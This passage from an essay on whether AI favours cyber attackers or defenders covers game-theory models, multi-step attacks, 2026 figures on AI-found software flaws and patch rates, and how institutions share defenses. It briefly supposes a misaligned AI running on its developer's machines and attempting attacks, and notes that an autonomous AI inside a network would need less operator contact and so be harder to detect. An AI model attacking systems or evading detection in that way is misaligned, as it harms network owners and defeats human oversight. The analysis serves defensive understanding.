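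The defender does better if the two sides' tools tend to find the same attack methods. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and blocks a million methods, while the attacker's weaker AI finds a thousand. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no method left to use. If both draw at random from a common pool, the attacker needs only one method that the defender missed, and has about a 63% chance of finding one even if the defender missed only 1,000.

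### The steps an attack has to complete

A usable flaw is often only the start of an attack. Lohn explains that an attacker may need to get past a firewall, install software without triggering antivirus tools and send data out without raising an alarm. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack goes unnoticed only 35% of the time.

As with other layered defenses, an attacker that can keep trying will eventually get through unless detection makes the next attempt harder. A misaligned system that runs on its developer's machines could lose all its computing power after one detected attempt, while a criminal abroad may lose only one rented server.

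Some attacks skip most of these steps. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private information from publicly accessible servers. Withers adds that an AI system able to act independently inside a network would need less contact with its operators. That would remove one of the defender's chances to detect it.

Lohn collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for an offensive one. Several of these arguments match conditions that change the results of Blotto games.

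| Lohn's argument | Closest feature of the games | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one success | Weakest-link objective | More attempts, so defenders must stop a larger fraction |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Guerrilla strategy | Better protection for small organizations leaves fewer easy targets |
| Defenders can prepare for losses | Counting objective | AI can identify risks, but may replace manual backups |
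| Attacks take time | Time for a reserve to arrive | Faster preparation gives less warning |
| Defenders share what they learn | Shared defense | AI defenders can pass on discoveries to one another |
| Many systems rely on the same components | Shared exploit | AI can trace these components, but may also add more |

Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to all cyber conflict. Some arguments, such as the one about shared components, can matter much more than others, so counting the arguments on each side would not settle the question.

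### Are defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers exploit them?

Data from 2026 show that AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but that fixing them still takes a lot of human work. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. The table gives the totals as of November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
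| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than half of the reports went to them without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

The backlog of unpatched findings is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cited 26,153 findings and 421 patches in September. By November 2, there were about 11,800 more findings and 200 more patches. Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, also questions Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92% as high or critical in severity,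 while the maintainers rated 51% that way.

Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, describes maintainers who asked the company to send reports more slowly so they had time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed should count as one the defender missed. Suppose the attacker finds 100 of 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 900. On average, the attacker can use 10 of its 100 if the defender fixes all 900, but about 89 if the defender fixes only 12% of them.

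Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI is known to have found. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 of them against records of attacks and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Attackers had used one of the 126 flaws found by Anthropic's project that had public records by then. On these counts, defenders have fixed many more AI-found flaws than attackers have exploited. But evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw becomes public, and attackers may be using flaws that nobody else knows about.

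The figures on speed are less encouraging. For flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers were already using nearly a quarter of these flaws by the day of publication. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws, Poireault reported in October (*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). The 80-day and 87-day medians come from different samples, so the difference between them means little, but they suggest that many organizations are still exposed when attacks begin.

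AI may shorten the warning time further. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what it involved, before a public patch existed. Google Cloud's Francis deSouza, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually, but warns of a risky period before then. That risky period matches the middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, when both sides find many flaws and the attacker has the most to exploit.

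### When every institution defends itself

The shares of computing power given earlier are calculated as if all defenders were one player. But separate institutions each protect their own systems, and the largest have most of the resources. Suppose the defenders together have 10 times the attacker's resources, but nine tenths of those resources protect half of the total value and one tenth protects the other half. With average budgets, the attacker sends everything to the weaker half, where the two sides have equal resources, and wins half of its value. The defenders lose 25% of the total value, instead of the 5% they would lose as one player.

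One institution's defense also affects others. Suppose an attacker with 30 units faces a hospital with 10 and a bank with 40. The hospital and the bank each have many targets, the two sets are equally valuable, and the attacker knows both budgets before it divides its own. The table shows the outcome of the General Lotto game in three cases.

| Bank's choice | Units sent against the hospital | Units sent against the bank | Value the hospital keeps | Value the bank keeps |
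|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its 40 units | 20 | 10 | 25% | 87.5% |
| Buy 20 more units | 24.5 | 5.5 | 20% | 95% |
| Give the hospital 10 units | 24.5 | 5.5 | 41% | 91% |

If the bank buys more protection, some of the attack moves to the hospital. If the bank instead gives a quarter of its units to the hospital, both institutions do better. Before the transfer, the attacker has twice the hospital's force there, so sending more would gain it little. Once the hospital has more units, extra attacking force there becomes more useful, so the attacker moves some from the bank.

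Kovenock and Roberson found in their work on coalitional Blotto games that such transfers can benefit both allies, even if neither cares about the other's losses. This depends on one ally being much weaker than the other. If the bank and the hospital had 25 units each, a transfer from the bank would make the bank the easier target.

Institutions can also spend too much trying to move attacks elsewhere. In the earlier example of 50 targets worth 50 each, each unit of defense costs 1 and cuts the chance of a successful attack by 63%, and an attacker strikes one target after seeing the defenses. A single owner would leave all the targets undefended and lose 50. If each target has its own owner, every owner wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected of the others. In equilibrium, each owner spends a random amount between about 3.9 and 4.9. Their spending and expected losses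 add up to about 246, nearly five times the single owner's loss.

Shared detection has the opposite problem, which is that owners spend too little on it. Suppose a shared service would cost 100 and save each of the 50 owners 10. Together they would save 500, but no owner would pay 100 to save 10, and each would prefer that the others pay. Security companies partly solve this by selling the same service to many customers, though trailing-edge organizations may not buy it. Withers notes that defenders can pool threat intelligence and training data, while attackers often can't because they have to work in secret.

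Helping a weak neighbor matters most when its failure would harm everyone. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous design. Nine of them each have 10 times the attacker's resources, and the tenth has only as much as the attacker. If budgets have to hold only on average, the attacker steals the design half the time by attacking the tenth. If each of the nine gives 9% of its resources to the tenth, all ten have 9.1 times the attacker's resources, and the chance of keeping the design safe rises from 50% to 94.5%. If the nine spent that 9% on their own defense instead, the chance would stay at 50%.

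Some technology companies already help other defenders in this way. Anthropic has hired security firms to check the flaws it finds in open-source software, and Cisco has published a specification that others can use to build AI systems for security testing. But help has to match what the recipient lacks, and maintainers who are already behind on patches need people to write and test fixes more than they need another list of flaws.
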